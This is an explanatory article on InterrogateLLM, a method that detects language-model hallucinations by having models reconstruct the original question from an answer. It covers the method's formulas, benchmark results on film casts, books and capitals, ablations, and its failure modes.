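# InterrogateLLM: detecting hallucinations by reconstructing the question from the answer

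## How the method works

InterrogateLLM is a method for detecting false answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It gives a model the answer without the question several times, and each time the model writes a question that the answer would fit. If these questions differ too much from the one the user asked, the method flags the answer. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues described it in *InterrogateLLM*, a paper for the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

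A hallucination is a fluent answer that contains false information. The fluency makes errors hard to notice, since a wrong cast list for a film reads just like a correct one. InterrogateLLM is a *zero-resource* method, which means it detects hallucinations using only the output of language models, without a database, a web search or labelled training data. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier zero-resource detector, asks the model the same question again and checks whether the new answers support the first.

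### The interrogation analogy

InterrogateLLM takes its name and starting idea from police work, where investigators interview the same person more than once. Truth-tellers draw on memory, so their accounts should agree from one interview to the next, while liars have to keep track of what they made up. Yehuda and colleagues concede that the practice can fail, because some people repeat a false story consistently and some honest people contradict themselves when they misremember. They say their own method is fallible in a similar way.

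The psychological studies cited in the InterrogateLLM paper give the analogy modest support. In *Deception Detection Based on Repeated Interrogations*, Granhag and Stromwall (2001) had each of 24 witnesses interrogated three times over 11 days. Half the witnesses were lying, and both the interrogators and the 144 observers who watched on video were poor at telling which. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999) found that potential jurors took inconsistency as the strongest sign of an inaccurate witness. Yet when witnesses to a filmed robbery gave two interviews two weeks apart, no single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variance in their accuracy. In *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory for the truth*, Dianiska and Meissner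 (2023) found that, as expected, people repeated more details after a week from a true account (19.6 on average) than from an invented one (16.9).

None of this counts against the detector, because evidence for the detector has to come from language models, not suspects. The analogy is also loose because an interrogator who repeats an interview asks the same question again, which is closer to what SelfCheckGPT does. InterrogateLLM gives the model the answer and asks for the question.

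### From question to score

The starting point is a *few-shot prompt*, a prompt that opens with several example question-answer pairs, from which the model picks up the task and the format. With $q_i$ for an example question and $a_i$ for its answer, the forward prompt is

$$P_{forward} = q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n$$

The user's question $Q$ goes at the end, and the *forward model* $F$ continues the text with an answer:

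$$A^* = F([P_{forward}; Q])$$

InterrogateLLM has to decide whether $A^*$ is a hallucination. To do so it swaps the order within every example pair and places $A^*$ at the end of the result:

$$P_{backward} = a_1, q_1, \ldots, a_n, q_n$$

$$Q^* = B([P_{backward}; A^*])$$

Here $B$ is the *backward model*. Its prompt contains $n$ answers, each followed by its question, and ends with $A^*$, so the natural continuation is a question that fits $A^*$. The prompt does not include the original question $Q$. The backward model can be the same as the forward model, a different model, or an *ensemble* of several models. Yehuda and colleagues note that if a task has no example pairs, it is often feasible to write some.

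Each backward model produces $K$ reconstructions, and $Q^*$ is the full set across all backward models. The authors set $K=5$, so one backward model yields five questions and an ensemble of three yields fifteen. They kept $K$ small to save computing time. One round with three backward models took up to two seconds on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor.

Five reconstructions are of little use if they are all copies of one another. How much they vary depends on the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model assigns each candidate word $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and then picks it with probability

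$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that one candidate has a raw score of 2 and another a score of 1. At $T=0.6$ the first is about 5.3 times as probable as the second, and at $T=0.92$ only about 3 times. InterrogateLLM raises the temperature a little with every backward pass:

$$T_i = T_0 + \frac{i(1-T_0)}{K}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, K-1$$

$T_0$ is the model's default temperature, which was 0.6 for all the models in the paper. The five passes therefore run at 0.60, 0.68, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92, stopping short of 1.0 because $i$ stops at $K-1$. Yehuda and colleagues suggest that the rising temperature helps most with backward models that would otherwise give the same reconstruction every time. If a model still reconstructs the question at a higher temperature, the answer and question are presumably strongly linked.

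The next step compares the reconstructions with $Q$. A comparison letter by letter would punish harmless rewording, so the method converts each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. *Cosine similarity* then measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum:

$$C(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

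The score of the answer is the mean similarity between the original question and all the reconstructions:

$$sim(Q, Q^*) = \frac{1}{|Q^*|} \sum_{q^* \in Q^*} C(Q_{vec}, q^*_{vec})$$

The score is a mean, so if one of five reconstructions recovers the question by luck, it has only a fifth of the weight, though that can be enough to change the result in a close case.

The method flags the answer when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$, which the authors set at 0.91 in all their experiments. They chose this value using a dataset of Quora question pairs, not answers labelled true or false. With OpenAI's ada-002, the embedding model they used throughout, 0.91 best separated the pairs that were similar in meaning from those that were not.

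The paper is inconsistent about which side of the threshold $\tau$ indicates a hallucination. Yehuda and colleagues write that the method predicts a hallucination if the similarity "exceeds" $\tau$, but in their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, a similarity of $\tau$ or more returns "False", meaning no hallucination. The pseudocode must be right, since the sentence after the one containing "exceeds" ties hallucination to reconstructions that diverge from the question. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a later method that rebuilds the question from a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before an answer, and also treats low similarity as the warning sign.

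### A film cast, true and invented

One task in the paper is to name a film's cast, with questions such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?" Each example in the prompt pairs a question like this with its answer, for example a question about *Inglourious Basterds* (2009) followed by Brad Pitt, Diane Kruger, Eli Roth and the rest of the cast.

The table follows two possible answers from the forward model through five backward passes. One is the true cast (Robin Williams, Jonathan Hyde, Kirsten Dunst, Bradley Pierce and Bonnie Hunt), and the other is invented (Harrison Ford, Meg Ryan, Danny DeVito and Winona Ryder). The temperatures are the ones the method uses, but the reconstructions and similarity values are illustrative, not measured.

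| Temperature | Film in the question rebuilt from the true cast | Similarity | Film in the question rebuilt from the invented cast | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Jumanji (1995) | 1.00 | Sabrina (1995) | 0.91 |
| 0.68 | Jumanji (1995) | 1.00 | Matilda (1996) | 0.90 |
| 0.76 | Jumanji (1995) | 1.00 | Air Force One (1997) | 0.88 |
| 0.84 | Jumanji (1996) | 0.98 | Beetlejuice (1988) | 0.87 |
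| 0.92 | Jumanji (2017) | 0.97 | You've Got Mail (1998) | 0.89 |
| Mean | | 0.99 | | 0.89 |

The true cast scores 0.99 and passes. No film has the invented cast, so the backward model names a film with one of the four actors each time. The mean score is 0.89, just below the 0.91 threshold, so the method flags the answer.

The margin is thin even though all five films are wrong. This is partly because all the questions in the task follow the template "What actors played in the ... movie ...?" and differ only in the year and the title. A question about *Matilda* and a question about *Jumanji* share most of their words and most of their meaning, since both ask for the cast of a film from the 1990s.

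The rest of the reason is that the embedding model, ada-002, gives almost any two texts a high similarity. *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports a value of 0.70 for a sentence about a recession and a sentence about tulips. *Embeddings similarity threshold*, a blog note, gives an average of about 0.85 for the words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia". These checks are informal, but they fit a pattern described in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026). Trained embedding models place their vectors in a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated texts get a large positive cosine, and its size depends on the model.

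So 0.91 is a setting for ada-002 only. Tacheny applied a cut-off of 0.8 to the same 1,379 sentence pairs with six other embedding models. With one model 17.5% of the pairs passed, and with another 84.5%, while human raters put 24.5% at that level of similarity or above. This matters in practice because ada-002 dates from December 2022 and OpenAI now lists it as an "older embedding model". With OpenAI's newer models, the five words in the blog note average about 0.43. Anyone who changes the embedding model has to choose a new $\tau$. Even with ada-002, 0.91 may not fit well, because people on Quora word their questions freely, and a value that separates those questions well may not be the best one for telling two films apart inside a fixed template.

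### What the method assumes

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the backward model can reconstruct the question from a true answer. The answer must be specific enough to identify one question, and the model must be able to name a film from its cast, which is a different task from naming the cast of a film. The second assumption is that a false answer leads the model to a different question. The invented cast must lead it to something other than *Jumanji*, which would not happen if the model made the same error in both directions.

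The score measures how well an answer identifies the question behind it, so it indicates whether the answer is true only as far as the two assumptions hold. Yehuda and colleagues report exceptions to both, including cast lists with only one wrong name.

### Reverse validation, the closest earlier idea

Ten months before the ACL meeting, Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) of Peking University published a detector that also works backwards from the answer towards its source. In *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, they treat a language model as a database of entities, such as people, places and organisations. *InterrogateLLM* does not cite their paper.

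Reverse validation checks a whole passage about one entity in three stages. The model first turns the passage into a query that must not name the entity, either a question or a numbered list of features. The model then answers the query. Finally, a program compares the answer with the entity's name, and the passage counts as factual only if the two match. In the list version, the model must also report what percentage of the features its answer satisfies, and the passage fails if the figure is 90% or less.

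To test the idea, Yang and colleagues built the PHD benchmark from 300 short encyclopedia articles that ChatGPT wrote about entities with few, a moderate number or many Google results, 100 of each. Human annotators found false or unverifiable content in 40, 24 and 14 of them respectively. Detection was scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are really false with the share of false passages caught, and where 100 is perfect. The list version scored 59.1 and the question version 52.3. Calling every passage false scores 41.3, so both versions help detect false passages, though only modestly.

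InterrogateLLM reconstructs the full question rather than the entity that reverse validation recovers. It also repeats the reconstruction at several temperatures and scores the results by similarity, whereas reverse validation runs once at temperature 0 and requires an exact match of names. Exact matching can reject a correct answer that uses a variant of the name. For a passage on "Maximilian II Emanuel", the model returned "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", who is the same man, but the program marked the passage as false. Comparing embeddings allows for such variation, but it can also give a question about the wrong film a score close to 0.9.

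InterrogateLLM has no equivalent of the ban on naming the entity. The paper's sample answers happen not to need one, because they list actors without the film's title and give a capital without its country. If an answer began "The cast of Jumanji was", the backward model could copy the title regardless of which actors were listed.

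## The authors' tests on films, books and capital cities

Yehuda and colleagues found no existing dataset for detecting hallucinations in answers to few-shot prompts, so they adapted three public datasets. Each contains the facts that the questions ask for, which lets a short program label every answer true or false. The labels serve only to score the detector, which has no access to the facts.

### The tasks and their labels

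For the film task, Yehuda and colleagues sampled 3,000 titles from a collection of 45,000 films released before July 2017. The model gets the title and year and has to name the cast. For the book task, they used 3,000 titles from an Amazon catalogue of more than 200,000, and the model has to give the author and the year of publication. In the third task, the model has to name the capitals of 181 countries.

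The film label depends on *intersection over union* (IOU), the number of names that appear in both of two lists divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$IOU = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A \cup R|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of names in the model's answer and $R$ is the cast in the dataset. If the IOU is below 80%, the answer counts as a hallucination.

This differs from the usual meaning of the word. For a film with a cast of twelve, an answer with nine correct names and no invented ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, and counts as false. An answer with all twelve names plus one invented actor scores 12/13, or 0.92, and counts as true. It would still count as true with three invented actors, since 12/15 is exactly 0.80. The rule is harsher on short answers when the cast is longer. The paper's sample answer for *Jumanji* lists 26 people. If that list is the reference, an answer with only the first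 five names scores 5/26, or 0.19.

The rule also affects the detector's measured performance. If an answer lists only nine correct names from a longer cast, the backward model will probably still name the film, so the method will accept the answer and be marked as missing a hallucination. This makes the detector look worse than it is. If an answer lists the full cast plus one invented name, the backward model can name the film just as easily, but the rule labels this answer correct, so accepting it counts as a success and makes the detector look better than it is. The paper does not report how common either kind of answer is.

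It is also unclear how strictly the film rule is applied in practice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested their own detector on the same three datasets and followed the same labelling rules. They treated a three-name answer about the 1944 film *House of Frankenstein* (Boris Karloff, J. Carrol Naish and Lon Chaney Jr.) as correct. Three names can cover 80% of the reference cast only if it lists three or fewer, so either the reference for that film is very short or Liu and colleagues applied a looser rule.

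For books, both the author and the year have to match. One answer in the paper by Liu and colleagues correctly names Spencer Johnson as the author of *Who Moved My Cheese?* but counts as false because it gives the year as 1996 instead of 1998. The year in a bookseller's catalogue may belong to a later edition. Carlo D'Este's *Decision in Normandy* first came out in 1983, but the sample answer in the InterrogateLLM paper gives 1991, so a model that gave the original date would fail. The InterrogateLLM paper states no separate rule for capitals, but presumably the answer has to give the city that the dataset lists.

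### How often the models were wrong

The answers came from GPT-3 and from two sizes of Llama-2, Meta's open model, with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Yehuda and colleagues report these hallucination rates:

| Task | Questions | GPT-3 | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film casts | 3,000 | 37% | 87% | 72% |
| Author and year of a book | 3,000 | 38% | 66% | 58% |
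| Capital cities | 181 | 0% | 25% | 60% |

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Llama-2 from July 2023, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The film rates also include answers that were merely incomplete, so 87% does not mean that Llama-2 7B invented actors in 87% of its answers.

Llama-2 13B got 60% of the capitals wrong, against 25% for the smaller Llama-2 model, although the 13B model did better on films and books. The paper does not explain this. A larger model of the same family should get at least as many capitals right, so the cause may be the prompt or the way the program matched answers to the dataset.

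### AUC and balanced accuracy

Yehuda and colleagues score the detector in two ways. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the detector ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. For InterrogateLLM, "more suspect" means a lower similarity score $s$:

$$AUC = P(s_{false} < s_{true})$$

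with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold $\tau$.

*Balanced accuracy* measures the yes-or-no decisions at one fixed threshold, here 0.91:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{false answers flagged}}{\text{all false answers}} + \frac{\text{true answers passed}}{\text{all true answers}}\right)$$

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading on these tasks. A program that flagged every film answer from Llama-2 7B as false would be right 87% of the time without distinguishing true answers from false ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, because it would flag all the false answers and pass none of the true ones.

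AUC and balanced accuracy can disagree sharply. One of the paper's baselines skips the reconstruction and compares the ada-002 embedding of the question with that of the answer. On film answers from Llama-2 7B, its AUC is 0.770, so it ranks answers better than chance, but its balanced accuracy is 0.501, which is close to chance. The similarity between a question and its answer rarely reaches the 0.91 threshold, so this baseline probably flags almost every answer as a hallucination.

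### Scores by task

The table shows InterrogateLLM with five reconstructions per backward model and rising temperatures. For each forward model, it gives the results of checks by that model itself, by GPT-3, and by the ensemble of all three models.

| Forward model | Backward model | AUC: films | AUC: books | AUC: capitals | Balanced accuracy: films | Balanced accuracy: books | Balanced accuracy: capitals |
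|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.709 | – | 0.739 | 0.673 | 0.994* |
| GPT-3 | Ensemble | 0.818 | 0.710 | – | 0.699 | 0.656 | 0.983* |
| Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 7B | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.959 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.958 |
| Llama-2 7B | GPT-3 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.965 | 0.786 | 0.787 | 0.952 |
| Llama-2 7B | Ensemble | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.951 | 0.813 | 0.761 | 0.948 |
| Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 13B | 0.801 | 0.771 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.991 |
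| Llama-2 13B | GPT-3 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.982 |
| Llama-2 13B | Ensemble | 0.842 | 0.807 | 0.992 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.964 |

\* Plain accuracy. GPT-3 made no mistakes on capitals, so there were no false answers to catch.

The high scores on capital cities are weak evidence for the method. With GPT-3's answers, the only possible error is flagging a correct answer as a hallucination. A score of 0.994 corresponds to one such error among 181 countries, and 0.983 to three. With the Llama-2 models, even crude baselines do well. SBERT, an older sentence-embedding model, reaches an AUC of 0.957 on Llama-2 7B's answers by comparing the question with the answer, slightly above the three-model ensemble's 0.951. Most of the difference between true and false answers on this task can therefore be detected without reconstructing the question.

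Films and books are a better test. On these, the two embedding baselines reach AUCs between 0.530 and 0.770, and every version of InterrogateLLM beats both on the same answers. SelfCheckGPT comes much closer to InterrogateLLM. Books are harder than films, especially with GPT-3's answers, where the best AUC is 0.710. This is probably because a book answer gives the backward model only a name and a year, while a film answer may include a dozen names.

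The ensemble has the best AUC on films for all three forward models, but on books it is about level with GPT-3 alone, and on capitals it is behind. In balanced accuracy, it is best in only two of the nine combinations of task and forward model, both involving Llama-2 answers about films. Yehuda and colleagues describe the ensemble's gains as sizeable "across the board", but their figures support this only for AUC on films.

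### The 81% in the abstract

The paper's abstract mentions an experiment in which Llama-2 hallucinated up to 87% of the time and the method reached a balanced accuracy of 81%. Both numbers come from the test of Llama-2 7B on films, with the three-model ensemble checking the answers. That accuracy (0.813) is the highest of the 24 balanced accuracies on films and books, and the lowest is 0.616. The twelve film values average 0.739 and the twelve book values 0.704.

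*In Search of Truth*, the March 2024 preprint (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), reported different headline figures from the published version, with hallucination rates of up to 62% and a balanced accuracy of 87%. Its tables list no model with a hallucination rate of 62% and no balanced accuracy of 0.87, and their hallucination rates and InterrogateLLM scores are the same as in the published version. The closest match to the 87% is 0.874, the *AUC* for Llama-2 7B on films with the ensemble. The authors may have read the wrong column, although that would not account for the 62%.

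The paper reports no confidence intervals, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. If 87% of 3,000 answers are false, only about 390 are true, and they determine half of the balanced accuracy. Assuming the detector is equally good at catching false answers and passing true ones, a 95% interval around 0.813 runs from about 0.79 to 0.83. The uncertainty is larger on capitals, where Llama-2 7B gave only about 45 false answers, making the margin roughly 0.04 in either direction. The four choices of backward model differ by only 0.012 in balanced accuracy on that task, which is too little to show which is best.

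### Which parts of the method help

Yehuda and colleagues also ran ablations, which change one part of a method at a time to measure its contribution. They first varied $K$, the number of reconstructions per backward model, while holding the temperature constant. When GPT-3 checks its own film answers, the AUC rises from 0.755 with one reconstruction to 0.773 with two, 0.782 with three, 0.786 with four and 0.790 with five. About half of the gain comes from the second reconstruction. The authors suggest that a larger $K$ might help, but judging by these results, the benefit would be small. Balanced accuracy rises less, from 0.710 to 0.721.

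On film questions, one reconstruction from each of the three models works at least as well as five from a single model. For GPT-3's answers, the three-model combination gives an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.790 for five GPT-3 reconstructions. For answers from the two Llama-2 models, it matches or slightly beats five reconstructions from the best single model. On books, five reconstructions from GPT-3 alone do slightly better than the combination (0.698 against 0.696 on GPT-3's own answers).

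The other two ablations test the rising temperature and the use of the mean similarity. The table gives averages over all twelve combinations of forward and backward model on films, with $K=5$.

| Temperature | Score used | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Mean similarity | 0.803 | 0.734 |
| Constant | Highest similarity | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| Rising | Mean similarity | 0.813 | 0.739 |
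| Rising | Highest similarity | 0.782 | 0.751 |

Raising the temperature adds only 0.010 to the average AUC, so the method works nearly as well without it. It raises the AUC in nine of the twelve combinations and lowers it in three, including Llama-2 7B checking its own answers (0.830 to 0.823). On books the average gain is 0.004, and on capitals the AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.977.

With rising temperatures, the mean similarity gives a better AUC than the highest similarity (0.813 against 0.782) but a worse balanced accuracy (0.739 against 0.751). Yehuda and colleagues prefer the mean because a single stray reconstruction can distort the maximum. That explains the mean's better AUC but not why the maximum has the better balanced accuracy despite ranking answers less well.

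The threshold is probably the cause. The highest of several similarities is never below their mean, so switching to the maximum raises scores and leaves fewer answers under 0.91. If this improves the decisions, the threshold was probably too high for mean scores, and the method was flagging many true answers. This fits with the threshold having come from freely worded Quora questions.

The results on GPT-3's film answers support the same conclusion. The ensemble ranks these answers as well as GPT-3 alone does (0.818 and 0.817), but its balanced accuracy is lower (0.699 against 0.739). A lower threshold might recover some of that loss, but no single value is likely to suit every combination. On Llama-2 7B's film answers, using the maximum reduces the ensemble's balanced accuracy from 0.813 to 0.772, so the higher scores make the results worse there. Choosing a threshold for each combination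 would require answers already labelled true or false, and a zero-resource method is meant to work without them.

### How far to trust a flag

Balanced accuracy gives the false answers and the true answers equal weight, however many there are of each. Someone who uses the detector faces a different problem: given that it has flagged an answer, how likely is the answer to be false? This depends on the *base rate*, the share of all answers that are false. With base rate $p$, a share $c$ of false answers caught and a share $t$ of true answers passed, the share of flags that are right is

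$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)(1-t)}$$

The paper does not report $c$ and $t$ separately, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.813 for both, which would produce the balanced accuracy in the abstract. It covers 1,000 answers at each of three base rates. The first is Llama-2 7B's rate on films, the second is GPT-3's, and the third is a hypothetical rate for a more reliable model.

| False answers in 1,000 | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of passed answers that are false |
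|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | 707 | 24 | 97% | 61% |
| 370 | 301 | 118 | 72% | 12% |
| 50 | 41 | 178 | 19% | 1% |

When 87% of the forward model's answers are false, nearly every flag is right, but mostly because the answers are so poor. Flagging every answer would be right 87% of the time. A pass is little evidence that an answer is true, since 61% of the passed answers are false. When only 5% of answers are false, a passed answer is almost certainly true, but about four in five flags are false alarms.

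The 19% depends on how the detector's errors are split between true and false answers. A detector that caught 95% of false answers and passed 67.6% of true ones would have the same balanced accuracy of 0.813, but at a 5% base rate only 13% of its flags would be right. If it instead caught 67.6% of false answers and passed 95% of true ones, 42% of its flags would be right.

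## Answers on which the method fails

InterrogateLLM can raise a false alarm by flagging a true answer, or miss a hallucination by passing a false one. Yehuda and colleagues report three of the six causes in the table but don't say how often each occurs. The other three are inferences from research on how language models recall facts and write questions.

| Cause | Example answer | Result | Basis |
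|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions share the answer | "1914" | False alarm | Reported |
| The model knows the fact in one direction only | The true cast of an obscure film | False alarm | Inferred |
| The backward model is bad at writing the question | "488" | Usually a false alarm | Inferred |
| The error runs both ways | "Sydney" as Australia's capital | Missed hallucination | Reported |
| Only part of the answer is false | A real cast plus one invented actor | Missed hallucination | Reported |
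| The model declines to answer | "I don't know" | False alarm | Inferred |

### Many questions with one answer

Suppose a user asks when the First World War began and the model correctly answers "1914". The backward model receives only the year, so it might generate a different question with the same answer, such as when the Panama Canal opened. The similarity score then drops, and the method flags the correct answer as a hallucination.

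Generating more reconstructions doesn't help, since each is just another guess. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because a false answer would score about as badly as the true one. If the model had wrongly answered "1915", the backward model would have to guess among the events of that year instead.

Film casts largely avoid the problem. The example pairs show the backward model that it has to name a film, and a list of several actors usually fits only one. Films that share a cast, such as the three *Lord of the Rings* films, are exceptions. An author and a year identify a book less reliably. "Stephen King, 1987" fits both *Misery* and *The Tommyknockers*, and the backward model cannot tell which one the user asked about. One of the paper's sample book answers also names the publisher, which narrows the choice, but the other two give only author and year.

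A later test suggests that the problem is often milder than the "1914" example implies. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran InterrogateLLM on CoQA, a set of conversational questions whose short answers could fit many other questions. With two small Llama models, the AUC was 0.69 for each, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 on ordinary trivia questions. This may be because chat models often answer in full sentences that repeat part of the question.

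### Knowledge that works in one direction

A model can list a film's cast and still be unable to name the film from its cast. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed this kind of failure with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model then supplied the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

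They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child for only 33% of these pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Training that discourages GPT-4 from discussing private individuals might explain part of the gap, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

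The 33% success rate is worrying for InterrogateLLM because it covers only facts that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, and a backward model given a true answer is in the same position. The test was also lenient, since it counted one correct reply in ten attempts as a success. InterrogateLLM averages its attempts, so a single success in five may not lift the score above the threshold.

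The likely cause is that language models learn by predicting the next word. A text that gives a film's title and then its cast trains the model to predict the actors from the title, but not the title from the actors. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models could reverse a fact only if their training also made them predict the item that came first. Their measurements suggest that models store the two directions as separate entries. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text does not fully solve the problem, because most facts are rare in a collection of any size. They reduced the problem by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact.

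The example pairs in InterrogateLLM's backward prompt probably help little. They show the model what kind of question to write, but are about other films. Berglund and colleagues' prompts to GPT-4 also included examples in both directions, one asking for a child of Barack Obama and another for Elon Musk's mother, and the gap remained. The gap disappears when the prompt contains the fact itself. GPT-3 then reversed nearly 100% of the invented facts, and Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got a similar result with Gemini 1.5 Flash. InterrogateLLM cannot do this, because a prompt that paired the film with its cast would give away the question.

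The length of a cast list helps more, because a dozen actors give the model a dozen clues where a parent's name gives only one, and one or two strong links may be enough to identify the film. Many texts also name the actor first, such as biographies that list the person's films. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could reverse some facts after training if they belonged to a larger set of related facts, as film credits do. False alarms should therefore be most common for obscure films with little-known actors. This is a guess, because the InterrogateLLM paper does not report how often the backward model recovered a film from its true cast.

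Newer models have a smaller gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models store the link in both directions but cannot always recall it without seeing the options. A backward model that reasons first should therefore raise fewer false alarms, but it would need more compute.

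Obscure facts are still harder to recall, even when a model has stored them. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those it had stored from the least-viewed fifth.

### Writing a question for a given answer

Even a model with all the relevant knowledge may be poor at working backward from an answer to a question. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models to write a question that fits a given answer. They used 3,443 question-answer pairs and compared each model's accuracy at this task with its accuracy at ordinary question answering.

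| Type of answer | Example | Pairs | Writing a question, compared with answering one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 100 to 999 | 104 | 900 | Much less accurate, by over 80 percentage points for some models |
| Number with text | 523 AD | 743 | Much less accurate |
| Well-known name or thing | Vincent van Gogh | 900 | Usually slightly more accurate |
| Obscure name or thing | *The Hunt in the Forest* | 900 | Usually slightly more accurate |

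Given the answer "488", GPT-4 wrote a question asking for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. It answered 77 when given its own question, so it could do the sum. Claude 3 Opus also answered many of its own faulty questions correctly.

InterrogateLLM sets a harder task than writing a valid question, because the backward model has to find the one the user asked. When GPT-4 wrote valid questions for answers that combined a number with text, about 40% of them matched the original question, the highest rate of any model. For "120 counties", for example, the original and generated questions were both about Kentucky. For plain numbers, no model's question matched the original.

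These results suggest that the method would raise many false alarms on "how many" or "how much" questions. Few of the answers in InterrogateLLM's own tests are numbers, since casts, authors and capitals are all names. Balepur and colleagues also gave GPT-4 five examples, and it still did worse at writing questions than at answering them. But their examples ranged from prime numbers to the *Titanic*, while those in InterrogateLLM follow a single template, which should make the question easier to guess.

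A weak backward model can also cause a miss. Some models give a stock question whatever the answer is. For example, Claude 3 Haiku produced "How many days are there in a year?" for the answer "800". If a user had asked that question and received that answer, the reconstruction would have matched the user's question perfectly.

### Errors that run both ways

Suppose the forward model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The backward model must then complete the question "What is the capital of ...?" for the answer "Sydney", and Australia is the obvious choice. The reconstructed question matches the original, so the method accepts the false answer. Yehuda and colleagues observed cases in which the same model gave a false answer and then reconstructed the original question from it. They report that an ensemble reduced the problem.

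An ensemble can help only if its members turn the false answer into different questions. If one model confuses two obscure films, another may not, and its question will name a different film, which lowers the mean score. With Sydney, all the models may write the same question. Even a model that would correctly answer "Canberra" might write "What is the capital of Australia?", because its task is to reconstruct the question, not to judge whether the answer is true. It would lower the score only if it wrote something else, such as "What is the capital of New South Wales?"

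One model that reconstructs a different question may not be enough to flag a false answer. Suppose two of three models recover the original question, with a similarity of 1.00, and the third writes a different one that scores 0.88. The mean is 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.91, so the false answer passes. If only one model recovers the question and the other two score 0.88, the mean is 0.92 and the answer still passes.

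Two of the three models in InterrogateLLM's ensemble are versions of Llama-2, so they may well share errors. Balepur and colleagues found that models from the same family were more likely to write identical questions, perhaps because they share training data. The ensemble did raise the AUC on films, but some of that gain may come from averaging more reconstructions. On capitals, the task closest to the Sydney example, the ensemble brought no clear gain. Mistakes like Sydney cannot have been common there, however, since even a single backward model ranked nearly all the false capitals below the true ones.

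### Answers that are partly true

If the model lists the real cast of *Jumanji* and adds one actor who was not in it, the real names still identify the film, so the backward model recovers the question and the method misses the error. Yehuda and colleagues report this third limitation with a similar example and call the hallucination "low-severity".

The labelling rule for films hides most of these misses, but the rule for books does not. "Spencer Johnson, 1996" gives the wrong year for *Who Moved My Cheese?*, but the author's name alone may be enough to identify the book. Small errors can also be harmful. An answer that names the right medicine for an illness but gives ten times the correct dose still allows the question about that illness to be reconstructed.

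One remedy is to check an answer piece by piece. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) describes a detector that asks a model whether each passage of an answer agrees with a reference response. This could isolate the invented actor, but it would be difficult to combine with question reconstruction because smaller pieces contain less information about the question. For example, the name "Robin Williams" alone could point to dozens of films.

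### Refusals

"I don't know" is a possible answer to any question, so the backward model can only guess which one the user asked, and the method will usually flag the refusal as a hallucination. An exception is a refusal that repeats the question, such as "I don't know who starred in *Jumanji*", because the backward model can copy the title from it.

Whether flagging a refusal is a mistake depends on the labelling rule. A refusal contains no false information, so it is not a hallucination in the usual sense. Deng and colleagues label it truthful, which makes the flag a false alarm. Yehuda and colleagues do not discuss refusals, but a reply that names no actors would count as false under their labelling rule for films, so flagging it would improve the detector's score.

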